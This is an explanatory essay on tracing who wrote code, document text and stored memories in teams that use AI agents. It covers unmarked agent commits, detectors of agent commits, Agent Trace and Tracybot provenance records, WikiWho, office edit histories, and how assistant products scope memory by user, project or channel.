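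One project shows how large the gap can be. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, used AI agents to write a machine-checked proof of a result in quantum complexity theory. Agents wrote all 126,367 lines of the proof library and made every one of the 2,778 commits in the project's history. The team then checked what the commits recorded:

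- 2,314 commits (83.3%) named a human account as author.
- 324 of those had a trailer that named an agent as co-author.
- 464 commits named an agent's account as author.

Only 788 commits (28.4%) carried any sign of an agent. In the early months, agents ran in the developers' own terminals and inherited the machine's default Git credentials. The team set up separate identities and trailers only later, but nobody had tried to hide the agents' involvement. The review record has the same defect, because automated agents posted 782 replies to review comments under the developers' accounts.

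We can't use this one repository to estimate how many agent commits go unmarked elsewhere, because it is unusual in having no code written by people. In most projects, nobody could run this check because nobody knows which commits the agents made. But the marks were missing here because of an ordinary default setting, and Alice's laptop has the same setting.

When an agent learns preferences from code, the mistake can reinforce itself. Suppose that in September the agent wrongly leaves annotations out of Bob's spreadsheet export and commits the file under Bob's name. In October, another session looks for code by Bob to learn his preferences. It finds the file, sees Bob listed as the author, and concludes that he doesn't use annotations. The only evidence for this is the agent's own error, which now looks like a sample of Bob's work.

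### Detecting agent commits afterwards

If markers are missing, a program might still be able to recognise an agent's commits from their content. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories. They labelled a commit as an agent's if its author was a Copilot, Cursor, Devin or Google Jules account, or if its message had Claude Code's trailer. They left out Codex because these rules don't identify its commits. They labelled a commit as human if it had no recognised marker and did not come from a known bot.

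They then masked the evidence by deleting lines with attributions, tool addresses and vendor templates and replacing the remaining tool names with a placeholder. They trained detectors on what was left. The main test used 2,704,768 commits from June 2025 to August 2026, in repositories that were not in the training data. Agents had made 5.9% of these commits.

The best detector, which used word frequencies in the commit message and the code change, reached an AUC of 0.859. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random agent commit higher than a random human commit, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But about two thirds of the commits it flagged came from humans (a precision of 0.332), and it caught about half of the agent commits (a recall of 0.497).

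These figures are compatible because AUC does not depend on how common agent commits are, but precision does. For every 10,000 commits, the published figures imply roughly the following:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| Human commits | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |

The detector flags half of the agent commits and only about 6% of the human ones, which is a real difference. But there are sixteen times as many human commits, and 6% of a large number exceeds half of a small one. In general, if *s* is the share of agent commits, *r* the recall and *f* the share of human commits that the detector flags, then

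precision = *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

With *s* = 0.059, *r* = 0.497 and *f* = 0.063, precision is about 0.33. If half of all commits came from agents and *r* and *f* stayed the same, precision would be 0.89. An evaluation on a balanced sample can therefore make a detector look much more useful than it would be in a typical repository.

A stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, did about as well as the word-frequency detector. On a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, it reached an AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples, compared with the detector's 0.799. After adjusting for the real share of agent commits, its precision was 0.143.

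Commit messages were more useful than code for identifying an agent's commits. A detector that used only the message did as well as one that also used the code (AUC 0.859), while one that used only the code reached 0.716. Claude Code writes long messages, with a median of 73 words in a typical repository, compared with 10 for people. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository and month, the best detector's AUC fell to 0.600. When they left Claude Code out of the training data, it fell to 0.524, barely above chance. A detector like this has mainly learned which agents write long messages. If Bob likes to explain his changes at length, it will tend to classify his commits as an agent's.

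The true precision could be higher than 0.332, because some of the "human" commits may be unmarked agent work. A study that labels commits by their markers would count 1,990 of the 2,778 commits in the proof project as human. Horikawa and colleagues say they don't know which way such errors bias their results, and they plan to inspect the high-scoring commits labeled human by hand. They recommend using detectors only to choose which commits to review first.

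A perfect detector could show that an agent wrote the April fix, but still not whether the agent was working for Alice or Bob.

### Recording attribution while the agent works

Since nobody can reliably reconstruct attribution later, the tools have to record it when the agent makes the change. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the company behind the Cursor editor, proposes a common format for these records. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a post by the company that makes the coding agent Devin, lists Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules and others as supporters of the format.

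A trace record names a commit and the files in it. For each file it lists the conversations that contributed, and for each conversation the ranges of lines that came out of it, such as lines 42 to 67. A range can have a contributor, whose type is one of four:

- "human", for code that a developer wrote directly
- "ai", for code that a model generated
- "mixed", for AI output that a person edited or human code that an AI edited
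- "unknown"

The record can also include the model's name, a link to the conversation and a content hash, which is a short code computed from the text of the range. To look up a line, a program runs blame to find the commit that last changed it, then fetches the trace for that commit and file. The trace uses the line numbers from the recorded commit, so the program must convert the line's current number to its old one, which blame can supply, before finding the range that contains it.

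This lookup has the same weaknesses as blame. Suppose the agent had produced a trace for its April fix. After June, blame returns Carol's formatting commit, so the lookup misses the April trace. The content hash doesn't help because it can match text that has moved, but not text whose quotation marks have changed. Telling blame to ignore Carol's commit would lead back to the April trace. Rebases are also an open problem. A trace for a Git repository stores the commit's ID, which a rebase changes, and Cursor leaves the handling of rebases and merges to each implementation.

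A more basic limitation for shared work is that the contributor field records a type and a model but not a person. "Human" could be Alice, Bob or Carol, and "ai" doesn't identify whom the agent was serving. A program can take a person's name from the Git commit, with all the problems above, or follow the link to the conversation if it has access. The type "mixed" also combines two cases that an agent should treat differently. If Alice edited the agent's draft, her edits are deliberate choices, and the agent can learn something about her from them. If the agent edited Alice's code, it can learn nothing about her from its own changes, but it may learn something from the lines it left alone. The format allows extra metadata, and one example in the draft lists a formatter that ran after the agent. A vendor could add the principal in the same way, with the same drawback as a custom attribute in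 PROV.

Agent Trace doesn't specify where to keep the records. One option is Git notes, which are short texts that Git stores separately and attaches to a commit without changing its ID. Albu, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Tracybot*, present an open-source tool that uses them and compare it with three others:

| Tool | What it links to a line | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Git AI | A whole agent session | A summary of the prompts |
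| Cursor Blame | A whole agent session | A summary of the session |
| PromptTrace | A single prompt | The prompt and the change it produced |
| Tracybot | The prompt that changed the code, plus the planning before it | Full prompts and responses, and earlier ones for the same line |

The choice of unit matters because a session may cover many unrelated tasks, while a single prompt may be only "go ahead". Tracybot's unit would probably keep Alice's remark that Bob wants docstrings if she made it while planning the fix, but a summary could easily leave it out.

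Tracybot saves a hidden snapshot of the files just before and after each edit by the agent, so it can separate the agent's changes from the developer's. When the developer commits, Tracybot attaches a note that links the commit to the snapshots. A note belongs to one commit ID, so an amended or rebased commit would normally lose it. Tracybot therefore has Git run a small program after each rewrite to attach a new note to the new commit. Git runs such programs on the developer's machine, so they probably won't run when Carol squashes a branch with the button on GitHub's website.

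For small edits, Tracybot compares the old and new versions of a changed block using BLEU, a score of textual similarity, and keeps crediting the block to the agent if the score is above 0.75. This prevents a formatter's changes from shifting credit for the agent's code to Carol. But the rule can also make it harder for the agent to learn preferences. Deleting the annotations from a long block changes very little text, so Tracybot may still credit the block to the agent, even though the deletion is the only evidence there of what Alice wants.

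The evidence that users agree with Tracybot's attributions is limited. Albu and colleagues showed 24 people screenshots of five scenarios, but none of the participants used the tool, and most had two years or less of professional experience. In four of the scenarios, more than 83% agreed with the attribution. Some found a choice between "human" and "agent" too simple for code that a model wrote and a developer then changed, and some worried that companies would use the records to monitor developers.

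A team can get much of the benefit with ordinary commits. Bob's September session could produce this:

```
author     Coding Agent <agent@example.com>
committer  Bob <bob@example.com>

Add spreadsheet export

On-behalf-of: Bob <bob@example.com>
Session: 2026-09-17-03
```

Horikawa and colleagues suggest that projects require disclosure and have an automatic check reject commits without it, which would work for these trailers too. If Bob then adds annotations to the agent's code, he should commit them separately under his own name. Blame will then show which lines he changed, and the next session will have a real sample of his preferences. This makes the history longer and requires a rule against squashing such branches, because a squash would merge Bob's corrections with the agent's draft.

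## What do document edit histories say about who wrote a passage?

Alice's team also shares documents, such as a guide to the invoice export. To find out who wrote a sentence in the guide, an agent has to use whatever history the document system keeps, because it can't run git blame on the guide. That history may be whole saved revisions, tracked changes or a log of single edits.

### Revisions, tracked changes and edit logs

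Wikipedia saves a complete copy of an article after every edit, with the editor's account and the time. The copies don't mark who wrote which words, so a program has to work that out by comparing them. Each Wikipedia revision comes from one account, but an office program may save several people's edits as a single version.

Tracked changes, which Google Docs calls suggestions, mark insertions and deletions in a document until someone accepts or rejects them. A Word add-in can read the author, date, text and type of each change through Microsoft's *Word.TrackedChange class*. A desktop interface, Microsoft's *Word.Revision class*, also identifies moved text, so an agent needn't credit a passage to someone who only moved it. But these records cover only edits made while tracking is on, and when someone accepts a change, Word removes the mark along with the name and date.

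Other systems log each edit as it happens. Excel's log covers the past 365 days and lists who changed a cell, when, and what it contained before (Microsoft, *Show changes made in a workbook*). A text editor can log each insertion and deletion in the same way. Some editors, such as Etherpad, also label passages with their authors by default, but Flöck (2016) notes in *Making Social Dynamics and Content Evolution Transparent in Collaboratively Written Text* that most don't.

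A log of individual edits is the most precise record of who typed a passage, but the person who typed it may not have written it. If Carol deletes Alice's sentence and Bob retypes it, the log records Bob as the author of every character.

### How WikiWho traces a word

Wikipedia editors often undo each other's work. In *TokTrack*, Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta (2017) tracked every word and symbol in English Wikipedia's articles up to October 2016. Of 451 million revisions, 14.8% fully undid another revision and 50.7% undid part of one. The second figure includes minor corrections as well as disputes, because any change to earlier text counted, however old the text was.

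Flöck and Acosta (2014), in *WikiWho*, introduced an algorithm that finds the original author of text even if someone has deleted and restored it. It processes the revisions in order, and for each one it does the following:

1. It splits the revision into paragraphs and computes a hash of each. If the same paragraph has ever appeared in the article, its words keep the origin already on record.
2. It splits the remaining paragraphs into sentences and checks each against every earlier sentence in the same way.
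3. It splits the remaining sentences into tokens, which here are words, punctuation marks and markup symbols. It compares these with the tokens of the previous revision that have not yet found a match. Tokens in both keep their origin, and the rest count as new.

Most edits change only a few sentences, so the slow comparison in step 3 usually has little text to process. WikiWho also credits each word or symbol separately, so a minor correction doesn't transfer a whole sentence to a new author. If Alice writes "Germany" and Carol turns it into a link, WikiWho credits Alice with the word and Carol with the brackets.

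### Alice writes, Carol deletes, Bob restores

Suppose the guide has three revisions, each with one paragraph:

```
R1  Alice   3 March   Exports run nightly. Totals include tax.
R2  Carol   9 March   Exports run nightly. Ask Carol for access.
R3  Bob    12 March   Exports run nightly. Totals include tax.
                      Ask Carol for access.
```

A program that compares only neighbouring revisions finds "Totals include tax." in R3 but not in R2, so it credits Bob. Some researchers correct for this by looking for revisions identical to an earlier one and crediting the restored text to its original authors. That doesn't work here, because Bob kept Carol's new sentence, so R3 is not identical to R1.

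WikiWho finds no earlier copy of R3's paragraph, so it checks the sentences. It finds the first two in R1 and the third in R2, and credits Alice and Carol. Bob gets no credit because he wrote nothing new.

For TokTrack, Flöck and colleagues extended WikiWho to list every revision that removed or restored a token. The three sentences would have these histories:

| Text | Origin | Removed | Restored |
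|---|---|---|---|
| "Exports run nightly." | R1, Alice | Never | Never |
| "Totals include tax." | R1, Alice | R2, Carol | R3, Bob |
| "Ask Carol for access." | R2, Carol | Never | Never |

WikiWho can still misattribute words if Bob rewords the sentence as he restores it. For example, "Totals include sales tax." doesn't exactly match any earlier sentence, and step 3 compares its words only with R2, which contains none of them. WikiWho would credit Bob with all four words, although three are Alice's.

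A tracker can also follow whole sentences as editors reword them. *WPTokens* (Joubert, 2026) does this for 153.6 million revisions of French Wikipedia, recording each change to a sentence as an addition, update, move, move with update, or deletion. An agent could use such a record to see that Carol had updated one of Alice's sentences, but it would need to compare the versions word by word to find out which words were Carol's.

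To test WikiWho, Flöck took six random tokens from each of 40 English Wikipedia articles. Three researchers independently searched the histories for the revision where each token first appeared. Crowd workers then checked 80 of the answers, and an average of 89% of the workers agreed with the researchers. After some exclusions, 218 tokens from 37 articles remained. WikiWho found the right revision for 95% of these tokens, compared with 77% for the best earlier algorithm. It was also about ten times faster. The accuracy gap was largest for articles with 5,000 to 10,000 revisions (93% against 64%). For articles with 100 to 500 revisions, it was small (95% against 87%) and not statistically significant.

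The sample is small, so the true figure could easily be a few points higher or lower. It also leaves out a few tokens whose origin people couldn't agree on, and Flöck acknowledges that this may have slightly inflated the results. Still, 95% is accurate enough for many uses. For example, *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2016), a study of Wikipedia's deletion debates, used WikiWho to identify who wrote each post.

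### What Google and Microsoft pass to programs

WikiWho needs a complete history, and office products often don't supply one. Google's *Method*, the reference page for listing a file's revisions, warns that the list may omit older revisions of frequently edited documents and that the editor may show a fuller history. If R1 were missing from the guide's list, "Totals include tax." would first appear in R3, and even WikiWho would attribute it to Bob. An agent with an incomplete history should record only that the sentence existed by 12 March.

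Google may also merge revisions. A developer writing on hawksey.info found that when several people edited a Google Form within about 20 minutes, the merged revision seemed to carry the first editor's name. If R2 and R3 were merged this way, the combined revision would carry Carol's name, and the history would show neither her deletion nor Bob's restoration.

Programs can also miss the editor's name if they don't request it. According to Google's *Manage file revisions*, the default list gives each revision's ID, file type and time, and a program must request any other fields. Reading the history requires at least write access, so an agent that can only view the guide can't check who wrote it.

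Microsoft 365 gives programs the content of each version of a file, with one timestamp and one "last modified by" identity per version. A program can compare versions to find what changed, but several people may have typed the changes listed under that one name. According to Microsoft's *Listing versions of a DriveItem*, OneDrive doesn't keep complete metadata for earlier versions.

The products also differ in how they label edits by their built-in AI. Copilot Pages has the clearest labels, naming both the author (Copilot) and the principal (the person who prompted it) beside generated text. *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026) announced a flag in Excel for the web for changes that a collaborator makes with Copilot. Users can also ask Copilot to list its own changes, but Microsoft warns in *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* that the history omits some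 edits.

According to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*, Copilot's edits appear as tracked changes if tracking is on, but Copilot can't turn tracking on. Hendrich (2026) announced in *Copilot in Word* that it now can, and Microsoft (2026) scheduled the general release for June and July. None of these three sources specifies whose name appears on the tracked changes.

In April, Google (2026) explained that only the user sees Gemini's suggested edits until the user approves them. In July, Google (2026) added comments that Gemini inserts on the user's behalf. Google didn't specify in either announcement whether Gemini's name stays on the approved edits or the comments, so, as in Git, a missing AI label doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

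A team's own agent can leave a better record by suggesting edits instead of making them directly. The agent's suggestion and a reviewer's decision to accept or reject it are then separate events, and the agent can store both. Google Docs has let outside programs submit suggestions since September 2026, according to Releasebot's *Google Docs Updates & Release Notes*.

### When the named person did not write the words

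Even a complete history shows only which account entered the text, which may have been copied from somewhere else. If Bob pastes a paragraph from Alice's email, the guide's history lists Bob as the source. WikiWho tracks text only within one article, and Flöck expects that searching across articles would take far more computation. An agent with access to the email could look for long identical passages and compare their dates, but it would find only the earliest copy it is allowed to read.

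Dictation and ghost-writing cause a similar error. Carol may type what Alice tells her, or draft an announcement for Alice to send. A document version usually has room for only one name, unlike a health record. AI drafting mixes the sources further. Releasebot describes a Google Docs feature from October 2026 that turns speech into a document and can draw on the user's emails, chats and files. A paragraph under Alice's login might combine her idea, Gemini's wording and a fact from Bob's email.

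Google's April release also included a tool that makes the writing style consistent across a document, even if several people wrote it. After Bob runs it on the guide, Alice's paragraphs are no longer in her own style.

The name can also be wrong. Legal Office Guru's *Why does Track Changes show “Author” for all changes?* explains that Word takes the name on a tracked change from a program setting and sometimes shows only "Author". If Alice and Carol share a login or a computer, their edits may carry the same name. An agent can sometimes tell their edits apart using other evidence, such as a calendar. Otherwise, it should record the account and leave the person unknown.

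### Approval and silence

Bob restored the sentence "Totals include tax" after Carol deleted it, although he didn't write it. This is good evidence that he wants the guide to include that fact, but much weaker evidence that he likes the wording, since restoring a sentence takes less effort than writing a new one.

Accepting a suggestion is also a decision, but how much it reveals depends on what the person had in front of them.

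| What Bob did | What an agent can infer |
|---|---|
| Accepted one suggestion and replied "yes, clearer" | He approves of the change and its wording |
| Accepted one suggestion without comment | He probably finds the change acceptable |
| Accepted forty suggestions with one click | Little about any one of them |
| Corrected a word in a sentence and left the rest | He read the sentence and could tolerate the rest |
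| Edited a different section | Little, because he may not have read this one |
| Never opened the document | Nothing |

Leaving a passage alone is evidence of approval only if Bob would probably have changed it had he disliked it. Let *r* be the chance that he read the passage, and *c* the chance that he would have changed it if he read it and disliked it. If he would certainly leave a passage he liked, his silence multiplies the odds that he approves by

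1 / (1 − *rc*)

Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that Bob approves of the passage. If he had a 50% chance of reading it and, having read it, a 40% chance of fixing something he disliked, his silence raises the probability of approval only to 56%. If Carol had asked him to review that paragraph, those chances might be 95% and 80%, and his silence would raise the probability of approval to 81%.

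Document histories rarely show whether someone read a passage. Flöck suggests counting the revisions or views that a passage has survived to measure how often people saw it and left it unchanged. But someone can add a revision by fixing a comma at the other end of the document, so a count of revisions may greatly overstate how many people read the passage.

People may also leave text alone for reasons other than approval. Flöck proposes several for researchers to test: editors may assume that everyone already agrees with old text, obey a note asking them not to change it, or avoid a page where others are arguing. A dispute can also end because one side gives up. Carol hasn't touched "Totals include tax." since Bob restored it, but she may not want to argue with him. Her deletion on 9 March is better evidence of her opinion than her silence since then.

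## How do assistant products separate one person's memories from another's?

Most assistant products separate memories by account. When the agent stores a note, the application attaches the identifier of the logged-in account, and later sessions retrieve only notes with a matching identifier. This is much easier than tracing the words in a shared document because the application doesn't have to work out who wrote a note or whom it is about. However, it separates people's memories reliably only if each person uses their own account.

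### Filtering before retrieval

A scope filter compares keys, which are fields that the application sets when it stores a note. The usual keys are user, project, team, agent and session. A session key limits a note to one conversation, and an agent key can keep a code reviewer's notes away from a calendar assistant. When Bob makes a request, the application gets his account from the login and the project from the open folder, and sends both to the store with the query. The store discards every note whose keys don't match, ranks the rest by similarity to the query and returns the top few.

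The store has to filter notes by person before ranking them by similarity. Suppose Bob's request retrieves the ten most similar notes, and seven of them belong to Alice. If the application removes Alice's notes after the ranking, Bob gets three notes, even if twenty more of his relevant notes rank lower. According to Zep's *Memory security best practices*, developers shouldn't rely on filtering afterwards for this reason, and filtering in the store also keeps the excluded notes from reaching the application.

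Suppose that, besides the four April notes from Alice's session, the agent stored a fifth note, "Prefers type annotations on every function", in August while Bob was working in another repository. In September, Bob's session searches for advice on writing a new function in the export module.

| Storage | Filter | What Bob's session receives | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per user | User is Bob | The August note | The export tests fail, and the agent doesn't know that they need the database |
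| Per repository | Repository is this one | The four April notes | The agent leaves out annotations and may push straight to the main branch |
| One pool | None | All five notes, and perhaps similar ones from other teams | Two notes without names contradict each other about annotations |
| Combined | User is Bob, or the note is a fact about this repository | The August note and the database note | The agent adds annotations and starts the database |

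The combined filter works best here, but only if the agent correctly separated facts from preferences when it stored them. GitHub has built a product on this design.

### GitHub Copilot Memory

Several of GitHub's coding tools, including its cloud agent, code reviewer and command-line assistant, share a store called Copilot Memory. As of June 2026, GitHub described it as a public preview with two kinds of entry. Repository-level facts, such as coding conventions and build commands, are available only within that repository, to everyone who uses Copilot Memory there. User-level preferences are available to one person across repositories, and colleagues' sessions can't retrieve them.

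The second kind is recent. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, the store held only repository-level information until 15 May 2026. Before then, Copilot could only have saved Alice's dislike of annotations where Bob's sessions could retrieve it.

Someone still has to choose the right level for each entry. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* announced on 26 May 2026 that the prompt asking for permission to store an entry now states whether only the user or all contributors will see it. If Alice reads the prompt, she has a chance to stop her preference from being stored as a fact about the repository. Bob doesn't see the prompt, although the mistake would affect him.

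The docstring note doesn't fit either level. Copilot creates preferences only from a user's own interactions, which protects Bob from hearsay because nothing Alice types can become one of his preferences. But Copilot could still turn Alice's remark into the repository fact "Public functions need docstrings", which would make Bob's wish from January look like a team rule.

Copilot stores each repository fact with citations to the code that supports it. In the design GitHub published in January 2026, an entry has four fields: a subject, the fact, the citations and a reason for remembering it. In GitHub's example, the fact is that the API version number must match in three files, and the citations are the file and line number of each. The entry has no field for the person whose session produced it, although Copilot stores repository facts only from people with write access.

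At the start of a session, Copilot puts the repository's most recent entries into the prompt. Before using an entry, the model is supposed to open the cited lines on the current branch. If they contradict the fact or don't exist, the model is encouraged to store a correction. If they support the fact, it can renew the entry. GitHub chose this check over a separate program that would clean the whole store, because looking up a few lines takes little work and a fact can be true on one branch but false on another. The check also lets Copilot keep facts from proposed changes that the team never merged, since those facts should fail the check unless the current code supports them.

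GitHub tested the system in three ways:

- Its engineers planted false entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the entries, but doesn't give the number of cases.
- They let agents fill the store while working on old tasks, with extra entries from abandoned branches, and then ran the code reviewer on later changes. Memory raised its precision by 3% and its recall by 4%.
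- They compared users with and without memory. Teams merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without. Positive feedback on the code reviewer's comments was 77% with memory and 75% without.

The difference in merge rates is substantial, and GitHub reports a p-value below 0.00001 for both user comparisons. These tests predate user-level preferences, so they show the value of repository facts. Because a user's own earlier sessions also add facts to the store, the tests don't show how much of the gain came from sharing facts between people.

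### Does a citation show that a convention is wanted?

Suppose Copilot had stored this entry in April:

```
subject:    "Helper functions"
fact:       "Helpers in the export module have no type annotations."
citations:  "export.py:12", "export.py:31"
```

In September the model reads both cited lines, finds no annotations and accepts the fact. It would do the same if only Alice liked the style, or if nobody had ever thought about it. The citations show only that the pattern exists in two places. The model can't tell from them whether anyone wants more of it, or how many functions elsewhere in the repository are annotated.

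GitHub's planted entries don't test this problem, because they contradicted the code and this entry matches it. The higher merge rate is indirect evidence that the stored conventions are usually acceptable, but Bob might merge a useful export and still wish it had annotations.

Expiry doesn't remove the entry about annotations either. As of June 2026, GitHub deleted any entry that went unused for 28 days, but the countdown could restart whenever Copilot validated and used the entry. The annotations entry would therefore survive as long as somebody kept writing helpers, and each new helper without annotations would provide another line to cite. The database note is the most useful of the four, but it could be deleted if work slowed over the summer.

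A citation can show that a convention is wanted if it points to something other than an example. A line in the team's coding standards shows that the team adopted the rule, and a linter setting shows that somebody chose to enforce it. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* advised teams to keep reviewed requirements in version-controlled project documentation or instruction files, where colleagues can review changes. User-level preferences can also cite the user's own words, which are better evidence of what the user wants than any line of code. No file can confirm that the user still has a preference, so GitHub leaves this to Copilot's judgement.

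### ChatGPT

ChatGPT keeps a separate personal memory for each account. As of late October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, this memory could draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Members of a business workspace can't transfer memories to each other. This separation keeps Bob's memories out of Alice's sessions, but ChatGPT can still draw on emails he sent her if she has connected her Gmail account.

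As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* described shared projects as collections of chats, files and instructions that several people can use. Sharing a project automatically restricts it to "project-only memory", and the owner can't undo this even after removing everyone else. Members' personal memories and custom instructions stay outside the project.

Inside the project, ChatGPT can draw on every member's chats. If Alice writes "keep the summaries short" in one chat, the model may find it while answering Bob in another. An icon shows members who created each chat, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the model receives that name. A member can also branch a colleague's chat and continue it, so a chat may contain messages from two people. ChatGPT has no list of the project's memories, so Bob would have to search the chats to check for Alice's request.

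Group chats, in which several people and ChatGPT shared one conversation, had a stricter rule. When they launched in November 2025, OpenAI promised in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) that ChatGPT would not use personal memory in them or form new memories from them. This rule avoids misattribution between sessions by carrying no memories into or out of the group chat. OpenAI is retiring the feature. According to *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since 9 July 2026, but existing chats were still readable as of November.

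### Claude

In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that ordinary chats and Cowork, where users hand Claude whole tasks, would share one memory. That month, TechRepublic reported in *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* that Claude Code's memory remained separate and that no setting would keep chat and Cowork memories separate on one account. By late November, users could turn memory off for a single chat or task, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Cowork sessions that ran on the user's own computer had no memory.

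At the end of August, Anthropic described each project's memory as separate from other projects and from chats outside projects. By November, Anthropic's *How can I create and manage projects?* described a different default, in which Claude uses the project's memory alongside the user's account memory, and chats outside the project can draw on what the project adds. Projects still can't use each other's memory, and a user can restore the full separation by turning off "Use account memory". A provenance record should state who can retrieve a note, because the meaning of a product term such as "project memory" may change.

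Claude's shared projects give members less access to each other's material than ChatGPT's do. As of October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Manage project visibility and sharing*, members shared a project's files and instructions, but each member's chats stayed private unless that member shared them. Anthropic doesn't specify whether members also share the project's memory. If they do, a preference that Alice mentions in a private chat could reach Bob as a note without the chat that explains it.

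In Claude Tag, a version of Claude for the workplace chat service Slack, memory "belongs to the channel, not to you", according to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* (July 2026). Notes from public channels are available across the workspace, while those from a private channel stay there. Anyone in a channel can read or correct its notes by asking Claude. This works well for the database note. But if Alice says in a public channel that she dislikes annotations, the note belongs to everyone, and it identifies her only if its text includes her name.

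### Google's voice assistants

Google's Voice Match identifies people by voice because asking everyone to log in to a shared smart speaker would be impractical. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, as of August 2026, each voice profile had to belong to a Google Account, and each account could have only one profile. Google allowed up to six people per home. When the device recognises a voice, it can answer using information from that person's account, such as calendar events.

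Users can turn this protection off. According to Google's *Turn off Voice Match for your home or device*, turning off Voice Match also turns off personal results, but users can turn personal results back on while leaving Voice Match off. The device then has no voice profile to tell speakers apart, so a visitor could presumably hear the account holder's appointments.

### What memory services leave to developers

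Developers who build their own assistants can buy memory as a service. Cloudflare's service divides its store into namespaces, which contain profiles. According to Cloudflare's *Namespaces and profiles*, a search of Alice's profile never returns memories from Bob's. But the developer has to decide whether a profile stands for a user, a team, an agent or something else.

Mem0 attaches up to four identifiers to a memory, for the user, the agent, the application and the run, and lets a program combine them in a filter. Mem0's *AI Agent Memory Governance* states that the service has no roles such as viewer or editor. A memory's author goes in an optional metadata field, which the article's example calls "entered_by". Mem0 also keeps a history of direct changes to each memory. It says this history shows who changed what, but the fields it lists are the type of event, the old text, the new text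 and the time, so the application should keep its own record of who made each change.

| Service | What it isolates | What the application has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Profiles within a namespace | The meaning of a profile, and a way to combine personal and team profiles |
| Mem0 | Any combination of user, agent, application and run | Roles, and the author of each entry |
| Zep | Projects, users and graphs (stores of linked facts) | The correct user, the source of each item, and permission for any action |

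Zep advises developers to take the user's identifier from the login and keep shared reference material in a separate graph. It can also copy a source's metadata onto the facts it derives from that source, so an application could label a document "author: Alice" and the resulting facts would carry the label. Zep doesn't do this for metadata on ordinary conversation messages, where most preferences appear.

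A system can also identify the wrong user. In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, Lum and Zhang (2026) built a system in which several agents contribute to one user's memory. The system mixed up users when trials ran at the same time and it used the requesting agent's identifier in place of the user's. The final design stores the user and the authoring agent in separate fields and treats a note as private unless its sharing setting explicitly allows sharing. In 450 trials with every note private, no note reached an agent that shouldn't see it. Lum and Zhang acknowledge that this protection depends on identifying the user correctly. The system still falls back on the agent's identifier if it can't find anything better, so it could still mix up users.

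### Permissions that change over time

A fixed scope becomes a problem when people join projects or change jobs. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a store that checks current permissions every time an agent reads from it. The store has a private tier for each user and a shared tier. Two graphs (here, lists of permitted pairs) record which agents each user may use and which resources, such as databases, each agent may use. Administrators can change both graphs at any time.

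Each memory carries a permanent record of when it was created, which user and agents contributed to it, and which resources they used. When agent *a* serves user *u* at time *t*, the memories it could potentially read are

M(*u*, *a*, *t*) = { *m* : A(*m*) ⊆ A(*u*, *t*) and R(*m*) ⊆ R(*a*, *t*) }

A(*m*) and R(*m*) are the agents and resources that contributed to memory *m*, A(*u*, *t*) is the set of agents that user *u* may use at time *t*, and R(*a*, *t*) is the set of resources that agent *a* may use at that time. Both conditions must hold in full.

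For example, suppose Alice asks a finance agent about late payments, and it reads the customer contracts and stores a shared note about one customer's terms. Bob can use the finance agent, but he is working with the coding agent, which has no access to the contracts, so the store withholds the note. If an administrator gives the coding agent access in October, the note becomes available, and if the administrator revokes that access in November, the store withholds the note again. Nobody has to find and relabel old notes when access changes.

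The rule protects confidential sources, but it doesn't check whom a note is about. The annotation note came from the coding agent and the repository, and Bob may use both, so he gets the note if it is in the shared tier. The contributor's name could help the agent interpret the note, but the rule doesn't use the name, and the description of the implementation lists only agents, resources and creation time.

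The system can also have a language model redact or anonymise a memory before saving it. Rezazadeh and colleagues used a rewriting step of this kind in all their experiments. Removing a name can protect someone's privacy but make the note misleading. "Bob wants a docstring on every public function" might become "Public functions should have docstrings", which no longer shows that this is Bob's preference.

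The design was tested on three simulated workplaces. In the first, five users asked questions about 609 news articles through six specialised agents, with no restrictions. Compared with separate memories, sharing memory reduced calls to the article databases by 61% when half of the questions were common to all users, and by 59% when three quarters were. Average accuracy stayed above 0.90, slightly higher than with separate memories.

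In the second test, four business roles had different levels of access, and the researchers ran 200 invented queries. Sharing reduced the number of calls again, but the queries had no reference answers, so accuracy couldn't be scored. In the third test, the researchers gradually granted and then revoked permissions while five users asked science questions. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources that their current permissions allowed.

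The savings are large because one person's research often answered another's question. News and science questions have the same answer for everyone, like the database note. None of the tests involved users who wanted different things, so the results don't show what happens when the shared tier contains preferences. Rezazadeh and colleagues also note that real workplaces may be more complicated than their simulations, and that a language model may occasionally break a policy despite the enforcement.

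### When an account is not a person

Mem0's article describes a married couple, Arjun and Meera, whose assistant stores a locker PIN under the identifier "arjun_family". A shared identifier makes sense for the PIN because they both need it. But if the assistant also stores "Prefers short answers" there, it will give Meera short answers because Arjun asked for them. Nothing in the logs will look wrong, since the filter worked as designed.

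Teams also share logins on test machines, and two people can use one account without sharing its password. If Bob sits beside Alice and tells her what to type, the assistant stores his wishes in the memory for her account. Per-user scoping can't separate the notes about Bob from those about Alice because both have the same key.

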